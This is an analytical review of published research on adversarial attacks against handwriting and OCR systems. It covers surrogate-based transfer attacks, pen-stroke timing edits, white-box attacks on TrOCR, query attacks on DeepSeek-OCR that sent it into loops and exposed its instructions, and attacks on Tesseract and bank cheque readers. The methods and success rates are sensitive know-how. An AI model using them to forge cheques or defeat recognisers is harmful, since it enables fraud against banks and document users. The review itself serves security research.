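The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The second depends on how far the surrogate's raw score for the right answer exceeds its highest raw score for a wrong one, and stops falling once the wrong answer leads by κ. The constant c sets the weight given to causing a misreading relative to keeping the change small, and the attacker tries several values. ZOO, the query attack that estimates gradients pixel by pixel, minimises the same kind of expression.

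An attack's goal affects whether its adversarial examples transfer. Suppose a letter has to move a distance of 1.0 in some direction before the surrogate misreads it, and 1.4 before the target does. With κ at zero, the Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past 1.0, and the target still reads the letter correctly. PGD with a budget of 2 moves the letter past 1.4, so both models misread it.

### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

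An attacker without a suitable surrogate has to train one, which takes labelled examples. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got the labels from the target. Their method therefore does query the target, but only to prepare the surrogate. It works as follows:

1. Collect a few images, such as ten of each digit, submit them to the target and record its labels.
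2. Train the surrogate on these images and labels.
3. Make a new image from each existing one by shifting every pixel by 0.1, up or down, in whichever direction raises the surrogate's score for the target's label.
4. Submit the new images to the target, add them to the collection with their labels, and return to step 2.

The third step concentrates the queries where the surrogate's output changes fastest. Papernot and colleagues also tried images of random noise, but the surrogate learned nothing useful from them. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. An attacker can save queries by switching to a fixed number of new images per round. Three doublings followed by three rounds of 400 new images would give a total of 2,000.

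The target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, whose online service trained models on data that users uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy and an undisclosed architecture. They then trained two surrogates, one from 150 other MNIST digits and one from 100 digits they had written on a laptop trackpad. The surrogates were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate. But when FGSM changed each pixel by up to 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered using the first surrogate and 78.72% of those altered using the second.

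The trackpad result is more important because it shows that the attacker doesn't need handwriting from the collection that trained the target. Both rates slightly overstate the attack's success, since they include the roughly 5% of digits that the classifier would have misread anyway. The changes were also large. As their permitted size grew, the classifier read most digits as 4s or 8s, which suggests that the changes were partly overwhelming the digits and not just exploiting fine differences between them. Binarisation would have removed most of the changes.

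Papernot and colleagues used simpler surrogates, logistic regression models, to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's classifier misread 96.19% of the adversarial examples, and Google's misread 88.94%. All these figures come from classifiers of a decade ago. They show that an outsider could attack a hosted model using only its labels, but they are little evidence of how vulnerable current software that reads whole lines is.

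### Changing the timing of a pen stroke

Tamura and colleagues published a stricter test in July 2026 in which the attacker never queries the target, even to train the surrogate. The targets recognize online handwriting, and the attack changes the spacing of the recorded points instead of adding noise to them.

Each round deletes one point and inserts another, halfway between two neighbours. The sequence keeps its length, so it fits any model without further adjustment. Here is an invented example with six points on a straight horizontal stroke, showing only the horizontal coordinate:

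```
original    0    1     2    3    4    5
edited      0    0.5   1    2    4    5
```

The attack has deleted the point at 3 and inserted one at 0.5. Both sequences draw the same line, but the second, third and fourth numbers have changed. A recogniser that processes the points in order now receives a stroke that starts slowly and then jumps.

The attacker chooses the points with a salience map, an estimate of how much each moment of the writing supports the right answer. Tamura and colleagues compute it on the surrogate with Grad-CAM, a method originally designed to show which parts of a picture influence a classifier:

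```
weight of channel k       w_k   =  average over t of  ∂z / ∂A_k(t)
salience at moment t      s(t)  =  sum over k of  w_k · A_k(t)
```

A_k(t) is the output of one learned filter (a channel) in an intermediate layer at moment t, and z is the surrogate's raw score for the true character. The weight w_k measures how strongly that score depends on the channel. The attacker stretches the map to the length of the sequence, deletes the point with the highest salience and inserts the new point between the two neighbours with the lowest average salience. The first and last points always stay. The attacker repeats these steps until the surrogate misclassifies the character or the number of rounds reaches a limit. Tamura and colleagues don't report that limit, but some characters needed only one round.

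### Results on three unseen kinds of model

The surrogate was always a convolutional network. The targets were another convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer. The digits and Latin letters came from Unipen, with 1,300 test digits and 1,235 test letters in each case. The Chinese characters came from CASIA-OLHWDB, which has 3,755 classes and 224,559 test samples.

Tamura and colleagues compared their attack with seven that add noise to the coordinates. Three of these adapt FGSM for transfer. Two use momentum, which carries part of the previous gradient into the next step to keep the direction stable. The third also smooths the gradient along the sequence, so the noise depends less on exact positions in the surrogate. The table shows percentage accuracy for temporal editing and three of the noise attacks.

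| Characters | Model | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Momentum and smoothing | Temporal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Surrogate | 98.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 | 67.5 | 25.5 |
| | Convolutional | 98.8 | 74.2 | 93.9 | 71.2 | 58.2 |
| | Recurrent | 98.8 | 95.1 | 98.2 | 80.6 | 70.2 |
| | Transformer | 98.2 | 92.0 | 97.1 | 83.3 | 68.8 |
| Capitals | Surrogate | 98.1 | 13.7 | 4.08 | 67.7 | 15.0 |
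| | Convolutional | 97.5 | 75.8 | 95.6 | 73.5 | 61.8 |
| | Recurrent | 97.7 | 92.5 | 97.1 | 78.8 | 60.3 |
| | Transformer | 95.5 | 86.2 | 93.4 | 75.9 | 65.0 |
| Lowercase | Surrogate | 97.1 | 30.4 | 5.96 | 55.6 | 18.4 |
| | Convolutional | 97.7 | 85.8 | 96.9 | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| | Recurrent | 96.5 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 76.7 | 59.7 |
| | Transformer | 94.8 | 89.1 | 93.8 | 73.4 | 62.0 |
| Chinese | Surrogate | 95.0 | 53.8 | 0.71 | 85.3 | 29.2 |
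| | Convolutional | 94.8 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 89.9 | 52.5 |
| | Recurrent | 96.5 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 94.2 | 53.6 |
| | Transformer | 96.3 | 90.4 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 47.9 |

Temporal editing did the most damage to every target except the convolutional network on lowercase letters. Another attack did more damage there, but the difference was only about 20 letters out of 1,235, too few to rank the two. On Chinese characters, temporal editing cut the transformer's accuracy from 96.3% to 47.9%, while none of the noise attacks brought it below 90%.

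The Carlini–Wagner attack, by contrast, reduced the surrogate's accuracy on Chinese characters to 0.71% but left the transformer's at 93.0%. Tamura and colleagues attribute this to the attack's minimal changes, which exploit details of the surrogate's own decision boundary. They also set κ to zero, so the attack stopped as soon as the surrogate's prediction changed. They did not test a higher κ, which would push each example further past the boundary and might improve transfer, but would also require a larger change.

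### How much does the salience map contribute?

The study has no control with random edits. Deleting and inserting the same number of points at random would measure how often a model misreads a character simply because the timing is irregular. The nearest comparison is with edits at points chosen by the size of the loss gradient. On digits, the recurrent network's accuracy was 88.8% with these edits and 70.2% with edits chosen by the salience map. The choice of points therefore matters, but part of the difference may come from the amount of damage. The salience points were closer together than the gradient points, and editing them changed the drawn digits more, with an average L2 of 14.3 against 9.92. Random deletions of neighbouring points would separate the two effects.

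The comparison with the noise attacks is also unequal. Coordinates run from −1 to 1, and most of the noise attacks could move each one by at most 0.1, or 0.03 for Chinese characters. Temporal editing has no such limit. If a digit's 50 points lie 0.08 apart along the stroke, ten rounds of inserting a point near the start and deleting one near the end would shift everything in between by ten places, so some coordinates could move by as much as 0.8. The recogniser's input would then change far more than the noise attacks allowed, even though the drawing may hardly change. The tighter limit on Chinese characters may also make the gap there wider than it would be at 0.1.

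It is unknown whether people would notice the edits, and Tamura and colleagues leave a test with human readers to future work. They did draw the characters as images and measure their structural similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Temporal editing scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on the Unipen characters. The noise attacks other than Carlini–Wagner scored lower and produced visible jitter. However, repeated deletions in one place can still turn a curve into a straight line.

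Having to alter the recorded sequence is a practical obstacle for the attacker, since nobody can control single sampling points with a pen. Recognition software could then undo much of the edit by re-spacing the points at equal distances along the line before reading it, which would return the six-point stroke above exactly to its original form. The edited sequences were not re-spaced before they reached the targets, so the results may not hold for recognisers that include this step. Test-time augmentation, a defence that combines a model's outputs for several altered copies of an input, might also weaken the attack.

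### Which digits were hardest to attack?

The digits 1 and 5 were the hardest to attack by temporal editing, and 6, 8 and 9 were the easiest. Tamura and colleagues suggest that the single-stroke shapes of 1 and 5 leave little room to change the class without visibly distorting the digit. This is doubtful, since many people write a 5 with two strokes and a 6, 8 or 9 with one. The number of curves may matter more, because deleting a point flattens a curve but leaves a straight line unchanged, though this would not explain the result for 5.

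Which digits the models confused also depended on the attack. Temporal editing tended to make them read a 2 as a 4 and a 9 as a 1 or a 7, while the gradient attacks made them read a 2 as a 7. Some confusions, such as 0 with 8, appeared under all three attacks in the study. An attacker who wanted a particular wrong digit might therefore choose the method accordingly, though the study tested only untargeted attacks.

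Tamura and colleagues see the same pattern in letters, which are more complex than digits and, they say, easier to attack. The results for the recurrent network and the transformer support this. But the unseen convolutional network was harder to attack on letters, keeping 61.8% accuracy on capitals and 70.5% on lowercase letters, compared with 58.2% on digits.

### Handwritten Chinese characters

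Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2022) knew of no earlier attacks on recognisers of handwritten Chinese characters when they attacked one in *Adversarial attack and defence on handwritten Chinese character recognition*. They ran PGD against a widely used network on the CASIA-HWDB image collection and reported a severe loss of accuracy. This was a white-box test because PGD used the network's own gradients, so it does not show that examples built on another model would have fooled the network.

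Tamura and colleagues seem to have published the only transfer figures for handwritten Chinese, and those are for pen recordings. There appear to be no transfer tests on images of handwritten Chinese, which fits a remark by Guo and colleagues that research on attacks against text recognition lags far behind research on images in general.

On Chinese characters, PGD reduced the transformer's accuracy by about 6%, the same relative fall as on digits and lowercase letters, using less than a third of the noise budget. With 3,755 classes, many characters closely resemble others, so a smaller change may be enough to cause a misclassification. But the Chinese models also had different layers and received sequences of varying length, so the number of classes can't be isolated as the cause.

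The second difference is that smoothing, which helped most on Latin characters, helped little on Chinese ones, leaving even the surrogate at 85.3%. Tamura and colleagues nevertheless treat it as the strongest noise attack when they compare it with temporal editing on Chinese characters. Plain PGD and BIM did more damage to all three targets, so the fair comparison is with them, and temporal editing still outperforms both by a wide margin.

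How the researchers prepared the Chinese data may also have affected the result. They joined all the strokes of a character into one sequence and removed the markers for the end of each stroke. An inserted point can then fall in the gap between two strokes, where the pen was off the surface. A recogniser that records pen lifts would receive different input and might respond differently to the edits.

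### What predicts transfer

An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of its success on the target. The Carlini–Wagner attack was the best on every surrogate but among the worst on most targets. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples With Adversarial Transformations* (2021) attributes this kind of failure to overfitting, in which the attack fits peculiarities of one model that others don't share.

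Larger perturbations transfer more often. In tests on their own MNIST classifier, Papernot and colleagues found that FGSM examples from one surrogate fooled the target in 22.35% of cases at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. The higher figure has little practical value because a change of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn the whole image mid-grey and erase the digit.

A surrogate that resembles the target also helps, at least for attacks that follow the gradient. Papernot and colleagues built examples on nine surrogates with ε at 0.4. The surrogate with the same architecture as the target reached a transfer rate of 75.74%, and the others ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%. Removing the convolutional layers reduced transfer most. The overall range of 32 points could decide whether an attack is worth attempting, though Papernot and colleagues call the influence of architecture limited. The results of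 Tamura and colleagues for PGD are also consistent with a benefit from resemblance. On digits, PGD reduced the unseen convolutional network's accuracy by a relative 25%, the transformer's by 6% and the recurrent network's by 4%.

More accurate surrogates may also give better transfer. Across the nine digit surrogates that Papernot and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is 0.88, and it is still 0.81 without the surrogate that copies the target's architecture. Architecture could explain this correlation, since a network without convolutional layers tends to classify digits less accurately and is also less like the target. However, Papernot and colleagues concluded from three surrogates for traffic signs that accuracy had no strong connection with transfer.

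Ordinary accuracy can't fully explain how well attacks transfer. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023), which covers the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs, warns that a surrogate may match its target on normal inputs but differ on adversarial ones. Comparing the directions of the two models' gradients is a more direct measure, and Papernot and colleagues observed that their surrogates' gradients correlated with those of their targets.

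Only the digit results clearly support Tamura and colleagues' claim that temporal editing transfers better to another convolutional network than to other kinds of model. Their Chinese results contradict it, with accuracy falling by a relative 45% for the convolutional network, 44% for the recurrent one and 50% for the transformer. On lowercase letters, the convolutional network was the least affected of the three.

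They attribute the broad transfer to the salience map, which they say finds the parts of a character that every model relies on. Another possibility is that uneven timing is unlike anything in the training data and would disrupt any model that reads the points in order. The random-edit control would help decide between these explanations, and so would building the examples on a recurrent network or a transformer instead of always on a convolutional surrogate.

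The same question applies to other transfer results. Watermarks designed to fool one network also made Tesseract fail, but *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) acknowledges that Tesseract may just handle noise poorly. It is equally unclear why examples built on EfficientNet harmed some Arabic-letter classifiers more than others. All four targets were compact convolutional networks, so their general type can't explain the difference, and no one has measured which target's gradients were closest to EfficientNet's.

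## Experiments on recognisers that return lines or pages of text

A recogniser that returns a line or page of text can get one letter wrong, lose half the text or add sentences that aren't in the image, so an experimenter has to decide how much damage counts as a successful attack. The two main experiments gave the attacker very different levels of access. In 2023, Beerens and Higham attacked TrOCR on handwritten lines with full access to the model. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that transcribes document pages, using only the text it returned.

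### Measuring damage to a text

The usual measure is the character error rate (CER). The word error rate (WER) works the same way but counts whole words. The attack by Sun and colleagues relies on a similarity ratio instead:

```
ρ(a, b)  =  2M / ( |a| + |b| )
```

Here a and b are the two texts, |a| and |b| are their lengths in characters, and M is the number of characters in matching blocks. To compute M, the software finds the longest block the texts share, then repeats the search on the text before and after it. ρ is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common.

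The three measures can rank the same errors differently. The table compares four possible outputs with the sentence "A robot may not injure a human being", which has 36 characters and 8 words.

| Output | CER | WER | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" becomes "now" | 3% | 13% | 0.97 |
| Only "A robot may not" | 58% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The full sentence, twice | 103% | 100% | 0.66 |

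The CER and ρ both hardly change when "not" becomes "now". Writing the correct sentence twice gives a worse CER than returning nothing. A CER above 100% always means that the output is longer than the true text, because turning one text into another never takes more edits than there are characters in the longer text.

The right threshold depends on the attacker's goal. Making a document unsearchable requires a high CER, but changing the sum on an invoice requires one particular error in an otherwise perfect transcription, so a high CER would mean that the attack had failed.

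### How one error affects the rest of the text

In DeepSeek-OCR, as in TrOCR, each predicted token depends on the text the model has already output. The recurrent network that read Uruguayan cheque amounts had no such feedback, so one wrong digit didn't affect the prediction of the next.

Feedback can help a model correct a misread letter. But after writing a wrong word, the model may choose later words to fit it, and the text can stop matching the page while still reading naturally. The model can also get stuck repeating itself, with each repetition making another more likely.

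Context is less helpful in a language where a small mark turns one valid word into another. *UIT-HWDB* (2022), a benchmark for Vietnamese handwriting, notes that Vietnamese adds accents and letter marks to the Latin characters. The words "ma" (ghost), "má" (mother) and "mà" (but) differ only in the accent, so a spelling check cannot catch an attack that adds or removes one, and only the rest of the sentence can show that the word is wrong.

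A separate language model can also correct the recogniser's output. *Reference-Based Post-OCR Processing with LLM for Precise Diacritic Text* (2025) repairs transcriptions of historical Vietnamese documents using ebooks as references. Human raters gave its results an average of 8.72 out of 10, against 7.03 for an earlier Vietnamese spelling corrector. The errors came from noisy scans and old vocabulary, not from an attacker. The method needs a reference text, which doesn't exist for a handwritten cheque or a completed form.

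### What full access to TrOCR made possible

Beerens and Higham attacked the smallest version of TrOCR, which has 62 million parameters, on 1,861 images from the IAM test set. They had to rewrite TrOCR's image preparation because gradients couldn't pass through the original code. The attacks were white-box, so the results indicate what an attacker could do with much more access than an outsider normally has. The *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* accepted the study in January 2026, but the experiments date from 2023.

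For the untargeted attacks, they adapted three methods from image classification. FGSM raises the model's total loss over all the word pieces in the line. The Carlini–Wagner attack adds up the leads of the original pieces:

```
minimise    ‖δ‖²  +  c · sum over t of  max( lead_t(x + δ), 0 )
```

The symbols are the same as in the single-character version, except that lead_t is how far the raw score of the original piece at position t exceeds the best score of any other piece. An original piece stops contributing once another piece scores higher, so the attack concentrates on the pieces that are still correct.

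The third method, DeepFool, treats each lead as a linear function of the pixels and calculates the smallest change to the image that would reduce it to zero. If a piece leads by 2 and the gradient of that lead has length 50, the change has length 2/50, or 0.04. Beerens and Higham added up these changes for all the pieces in the line. At each position, they considered only the second most likely piece, since it was nearly always the closest alternative.

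They then scaled every perturbation to a fixed share of the image's L2 norm, up to 0.99%. On a mostly white image, 1% corresponds to a typical change of about 0.01 per pixel, or two to three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary file. Within this limit, the average CER rose above 100%, although the changes were practically invisible.

The changes were far smaller than the 0.25 or 0.3 per pixel used in many experiments on handwritten digits. One possible reason is that TrOCR receives 384 × 384 = 147,456 pixels, 188 times as many as an MNIST digit has, so many more tiny changes can add up. The feedback between word pieces may also magnify the damage. The study doesn't separate these effects.

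The Carlini–Wagner attack raised the character error rate (CER) more than the other attacks when the changes to the image were smallest. FGSM raised it more when the changes were larger, but only after the CER had passed 100%. Much of the increase beyond that point came from extra text in the output, so FGSM's higher CER doesn't show that it destroyed more of the original text. DeepFool raised the CER least at every size of change.

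Beerens and Higham applied a single Carlini–Wagner perturbation to one line from the dataset at increasing sizes. At 0.1% of the image's norm, TrOCR's output stayed close to the original, but "Thetans" became "Rhetau" and "are" became "one". At 1%, it wrote somewhat coherent text that no longer matched the page. A clerk might notice "Rhetau" but accept a fluent sentence with no basis on the page. At 10%, where the change was visible, TrOCR wrote part of the alphabet and then repeated the letter k and a slash. The CER fell at this last step because single letters add fewer characters than whole words.

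In the much stricter targeted test, Beerens and Higham picked a random position in each line and chose the tenth most likely word piece there as the target. They counted an attack as successful only if the whole output exactly matched the intended text.

| Attack | Lines changed exactly as intended |
|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 25.7% |
| FGSM | 8.5% |
| Backward error | 8.4% |

The backward-error attack approximates the network as linear and solves for the smallest change that would raise the target piece's score to at least that of the original piece. It repeats this five times, taking half of the calculated step each time. Beerens and Higham tried each FGSM and backward-error perturbation at 129 sizes and accepted a success at any of them, which gave these two attacks an advantage in the scoring. They tested the Carlini–Wagner perturbations only at their original size because rescaling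 made them fail.

A targeted attack has to change one piece without causing the decoder to change the rest of the line. That may have been easier in the robot sentence, where "now" is as grammatical as "not", than with a typical tenth-ranked piece, so the sentence is a poor guide to how often an attacker could insert a chosen word. Even with full access, the best method failed on about three in four lines.

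It is also unclear how many of the successful attacks would work outside the experiment. The successful Carlini–Wagner perturbations were about 0.3% in size, which on a mostly white image is a typical change of three quarters of one grey level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the altered images would round these changes and might undo some of the attacks. The study doesn't mention rounding the images before testing them.

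Beerens and Higham argue that white-box methods are also relevant to black-box attacks, because an attacker can replace the gradients with those of a surrogate or with estimates from queries. They did not test either approach on TrOCR. Estimating gradients from queries would be particularly difficult with changes this small, because the probes used to measure the gradient would also have to be large enough not to be rounded away.

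### Attacking DeepSeek-OCR through its text alone

DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page into a few hundred vectors and writes out the text with its formatting. Sun and colleagues ran the model on their own computers, but their attack used only the returned text. They saved every submitted image as a JPEG, as an online service might, so the attack also had to work after JPEG compression.

The attacker tries to lower ρ between the new transcription and the one from the unaltered page. At each step, the attacker estimates a gradient from four random patterns, using two queries for each, and then tests the updated image with one more query. With 20 steps and one query for the original page, the limit is 1 + 20 × (2 × 4 + 1) = 181 queries per page.

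That is very few for this kind of search, which typically took Ilyas and colleagues thousands of queries per photograph even with confidence scores. On a page of a million pixels, a step based on four patterns is in theory only about 0.2% as effective as an equally long step along the true gradient.

The attacker also learns nothing from a pattern if the recogniser returns the same text whether the pattern is added to the page or subtracted from it, because ρ is then the same for both. If this happens with all four patterns on the first step, the image doesn't change.

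A tiny difference in ρ can instead cause a large change to the image. Sun and colleagues used Adam, an update rule that adjusts the step for each pixel to the size of recent gradients. On the first useful estimate, Adam moves nearly every pixel by the full learning rate, however small the change in ρ was. The learning rate was 0.03 and the budget was 8/255, or about 0.031, so a single altered comma could lead the attack to use almost its whole budget in one step. Later steps could reverse the change, but a smaller learning rate would have allowed a more gradual search.

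An untargeted attack counted as successful if the output was not empty and ρ was at most 0.05. For two texts of equal length, no more than 5% of the characters could then belong to matching blocks. None of the nine English pages that the researchers completed met this threshold. An attack that works on 28% of pages would still fail on all nine about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate success rate. Some of the nine transcriptions may also have been inaccurate, since a page could lose most of its text and still have a ρ above 0.05.

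The targeted attack, tried on Chinese pages, didn't change the output at all, so the search had no feedback to guide it. The criterion for success was also extremely strict. The attack had to reduce 1 − ρ, measured against the desired text, to 5% of its starting value. For an attacker who wants to replace four characters on a page of 2,000, the starting value is 4/2,000, or 0.002. It would have to fall to 0.0001, which corresponds to a fifth of a character, so only a perfect match would count.

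Sun and colleagues saw much greater damage on a demonstration page that they excluded from the formal test. The altered page looked almost the same as the original, but the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters and ρ fell to 0.0571. The model repeated one passage many times and then wrote out parts of its own instructions.

The extra length explains only part of the fall in ρ. If the whole original transcription had survived inside the longer output, M would have been 7,775:

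```
largest possible ρ  =  2 × 7,775 / (7,775 + 27,411)  =  0.44
```

The actual value corresponds to an M of about 1,005 characters, or 13% of the original transcription, so most of the original text was also missing or no longer in its original order. The CER would be a poor measure of this loss. Measured against the original transcription, it would be at least 253% because of the added length alone, even if no original characters were missing.

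On another demonstration page, the researchers tried to make the model write a particular phrase. The phrase never appeared, but the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters. In the TrOCR experiments, too, it was far easier to ruin a transcription than to control it.

It isn't certain that the search caused the damage on either page, because Sun and colleagues hadn't finished their controls. They planned to compare their attack with random noise, blurring and ordinary JPEG compression, and to submit unaltered pages repeatedly. If light random noise also sends the model into a loop, the loop is evidence of a fragile model rather than an effective attack. The researchers call their evidence "a small, incomplete pilot" and make no claim about how often the attack succeeds in general.

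The test pages came from a collection of articles, books, examinations, slides and other documents, not from a handwriting benchmark. No attack on a vision-language model reading handwriting appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Work on these models often concerns pictures instead. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for example, uses small changes to an image to make models describe it wrongly. Its targeted attack works on the vision encoder, the part that converts the image into vectors. Changing a transcription is a different task because the forged text has to be right letter by letter, while the same false description can be worded in many ways.

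### Treating a page of text as a label

To use a decision-based attack on a transcription, the attacker needs a rule for when the text counts as a different answer. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, used such attacks on OCR software by treating any change in the returned text as a change of label. They wanted to help teachers publish assignments that students can read but can't easily convert to text and paste into a chatbot. They attacked Tesseract, EasyOCR and the transformer-based GOT-OCR2, using images of printed text in a single font.

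The experiments tested three decision-based attacks. RayS lightens some blocks of pixels and darkens the rest by the same amount, measures how large this shift must be to change the text, and reverses individual blocks to find a pattern that needs a smaller shift. SurFree starts from an image that the software already misreads and follows circular paths, looking for a misread image closer to the original. ADBA tests two patterns with the same size of shift. If only one changes the text, that pattern needs the smaller shift, and the attacker keeps it without measuring exactly how much smaller.

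The definition of the border matters a great deal. The nine university assignments in the test averaged about 2,800 characters. If any difference counts as a new label, the attack can stop after causing one wrong comma, with 99.96% of the page intact. RayS stops once it finds a change within its budget, which may be why Salaun and colleagues found its effect moderate. ADBA, which can continue until its queries run out, did the most damage of the three. A border that required a CER of at least 50% would suit the teachers' purpose better, but the attacker would then need to know the correct text and could not use smaller errors to guide the attack.

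The largest error rates in the study came from visible changes that involved no search, such as altered spacing, stripes and specks. Together they raised Tesseract's CER on the assignments from 2.3% to 100% and its WER from 10.7% to 100%. Both rates would be 100% if Tesseract had returned no text. For GOT-OCR2, the CER rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, while the WER fell slightly, from 63.3% to 61.9%. That model had already got most of the words wrong on the unaltered pages, so those pages are a poor test of how well it resists an attack.

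On a set of school reading passages, the same kinds of changes raised Tesseract's CER to only 38.8% but its WER to 99.9%. Salaun and colleagues removed all spaces before calculating the CER but used them to separate words for the WER. If the altered spacing made Tesseract split or join words, each mistake would raise the WER without affecting the CER. Tesseract may therefore have read every letter correctly in some of the words counted as wrong.

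## Tests on OCR software in real use

Most of the targets so far were models that researchers trained or downloaded for an experiment. A few studies have attacked software that other people rely on: Tesseract, US banks' cheque-reading software, and two recognition services run by the Chinese company Baidu. Only the test on cheques involved handwriting.

### Printed words in Tesseract

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, altered images of printed words so that Tesseract read them as their antonyms. They chose 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire", and rendered the words in 16 fonts. Depending on the font, version 4.00 alpha misread between 79% and 97% of the altered words this way. This was a white-box attack. Tesseract's weights are public, so the researchers could load them into their own copy of the network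 and compute gradients.

A single misread word can greatly affect a program that uses the OCR output. Song and Shmatikov took 250 film reviews that a classifier had correctly labelled as positive or negative, and altered images of them so that Tesseract would misread a few words. The classifier then mislabelled every review. In an earlier test on the text alone, changing 1% to 2% of the words was enough to reverse the classifier's label.

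In 2020, Balkanski and colleagues attacked Tesseract 4.1.1 with SCAR, their gradient-free greedy search for damaging pixel flips. They used 100 images, each showing one printed four-letter word that Tesseract read correctly. For about half of them, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract read a different English word. With only 100 images, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 60%.

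Balkanski and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the output was in the dictionary. If Tesseract read "one" as "oe", or returned nothing, the attack had failed, so the share of words that one flip could damage in some way must be higher than the success rate. The same rule may explain why SCAR never came close to the 100% it had reached on digits. The researchers suggest that many words are several letters away from the nearest other word. Short words usually have closer neighbours than long ones, so the result for four-letter words probably overstates how easily an attacker could replace a longer word.

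The Pointwise attack had the highest success rate in this test and uses only the returned text, so hiding confidence values would not have protected Tesseract.

These results are evidence only about printed text. Tesseract is designed for print and would misread much handwriting without any attack. A handwriting recogniser learns from many people's versions of each letter. That variety might make it more tolerant of a stray pixel, or it might leave it less certain of each letter and easier to push into an error. The Tesseract test can't show which is true.

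Because Tesseract is open source, an attacker can run a copy and query it without limit. Matching the target's version and the way it prepares images is harder. Song and Shmatikov's images failed on Tesseract's older recogniser, which cuts text into characters first. They also failed on OCRopus, another open-source program, because its binarisation removed almost all of the changes. An altered word also could not be reused in a different document, because Tesseract's reading of a word depends on the words around it.

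### Cheques that the software reads twice

A cheque gives its amount in both figures and words. The software that Balkanski and colleagues licensed from suppliers to major US banks reads the two with separate models. It flags the cheque if the amounts disagree or if the models' confidence is too low. An attack that makes the software read "401" as "701" therefore fails unless the software also reads the words as seven hundred and one.

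Choosing which wrong amount to aim for was difficult because each model returned confidence values for only its few most likely amounts. On an unaltered cheque, the two lists might share only the true amount. The attack had to lower both models' confidence in the true amount until the same wrong amount appeared in both lists before it could push the models towards it.

The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 11% to 25%. SCAR did far better on the Uruguayan cheque amounts, where it had to fool only one model and any wrong amount counted as a success. Having to fool the second reading probably explains much of the difference, but the software and the cheques also differed.

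In about three quarters of the successes, both models gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. (The study gives 76.5%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of cheques out of 19.) For these high-confidence successes, the averages were as follows:

| Part of the cheque | Queries | Pixels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in figures | 1,615 | 11.8 |
| Amount in words | 8,757 | 14.9 |

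The images were about 1,000 pixels wide, so the changes were tiny. The two parts together took an average of more than 10,000 queries per cheque, excluding failed attempts. If failed attempts used as many queries as successful ones, each success would take about 60,000 queries. Balkanski and colleagues say that access to such software is limited and that each query is expensive. They also had the confidence values, which someone paying in a cheque would not normally see.

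This is the best evidence that software in real use can misread handwriting under a black-box attack, but the researchers tested only image files, so they did not show that the changes would survive on paper. They attacked the reading software alone, not a bank's whole process, in which the person who wrote the cheque might notice the wrong sum on a statement. They don't name the products or give version numbers, so readers can't tell whether the suppliers have since fixed the weakness. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test.

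### Watermarks that carried over to Tesseract

Grey noise is easy to see on white paper, but readers are used to ignoring a faint word or logo printed across a page. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) hides adversarial changes inside such a watermark. The researchers made the images using the gradients of a network trained mainly on printed Chinese, then gave the same images to what they describe as the latest version of Tesseract.

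The tests used 158 sentences in which replacing one character with a similar-looking one would reverse the meaning. The table gives the percentage of images that each program misread in any way, followed by the percentage that it misread exactly as the attacker intended.

| Where the changes were | Source network: any error | Source network: intended error | Tesseract: any error | Tesseract: intended error |
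|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the image | 93.7 | 92.4 | 84.2 | 19.6 |
| Inside a watermark | 61.4 | 60.8 | 88.0 | 19.0 |
| Inside a watermark, darkening only | 53.2 | 52.5 | 88.6 | 19.6 |
| On top of a ready-made watermark | 71.5 | 55.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Along the edges of characters | 88.0 | 87.3 | 83.5 | 19.6 |
| Ready-made watermark, no attack | 37.9 | n/a | 17.1 | n/a |

All three attacks that used a watermark caused more errors in Tesseract than in the network they were designed to fool. That would be odd if the errors came from weaknesses the two systems share. A simpler explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that Tesseract is inaccurate on noisy images. The plain watermark caused far fewer errors, so the added noise clearly mattered, but random noise of the same strength might have caused just as many errors as the attacks did. The researchers did not test this or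 report how many of the unmarked sentences Tesseract misread.

The intended errors are better evidence of transfer, because random damage would rarely produce one particular character. But four quite different attacks each produced 30 or 31 of them, perhaps because the same 30 or so sentences contained characters that Tesseract easily confuses anyway. A list of the sentences that each attack changed would show whether they were the same ones, but the study doesn't include it.

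In *FAWA*, a later paper by the same group, Chen, Sun and Xu added plain watermarks to computer-rendered English text that the open-source program Calamari-OCR had read perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 77% for text in Georgia and to 7% for text in Courier, which has thinner strokes. By adding computed changes to the watermarks, they could then choose which wrong text Calamari produced, with a success rate of 100%. This was a white-box attack, and they didn't try the images on Tesseract or any other program. They also used the method with the correct text as the target, and the altered watermarks restored Calamari's accuracy to 100%.

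### Baidu's recognition services

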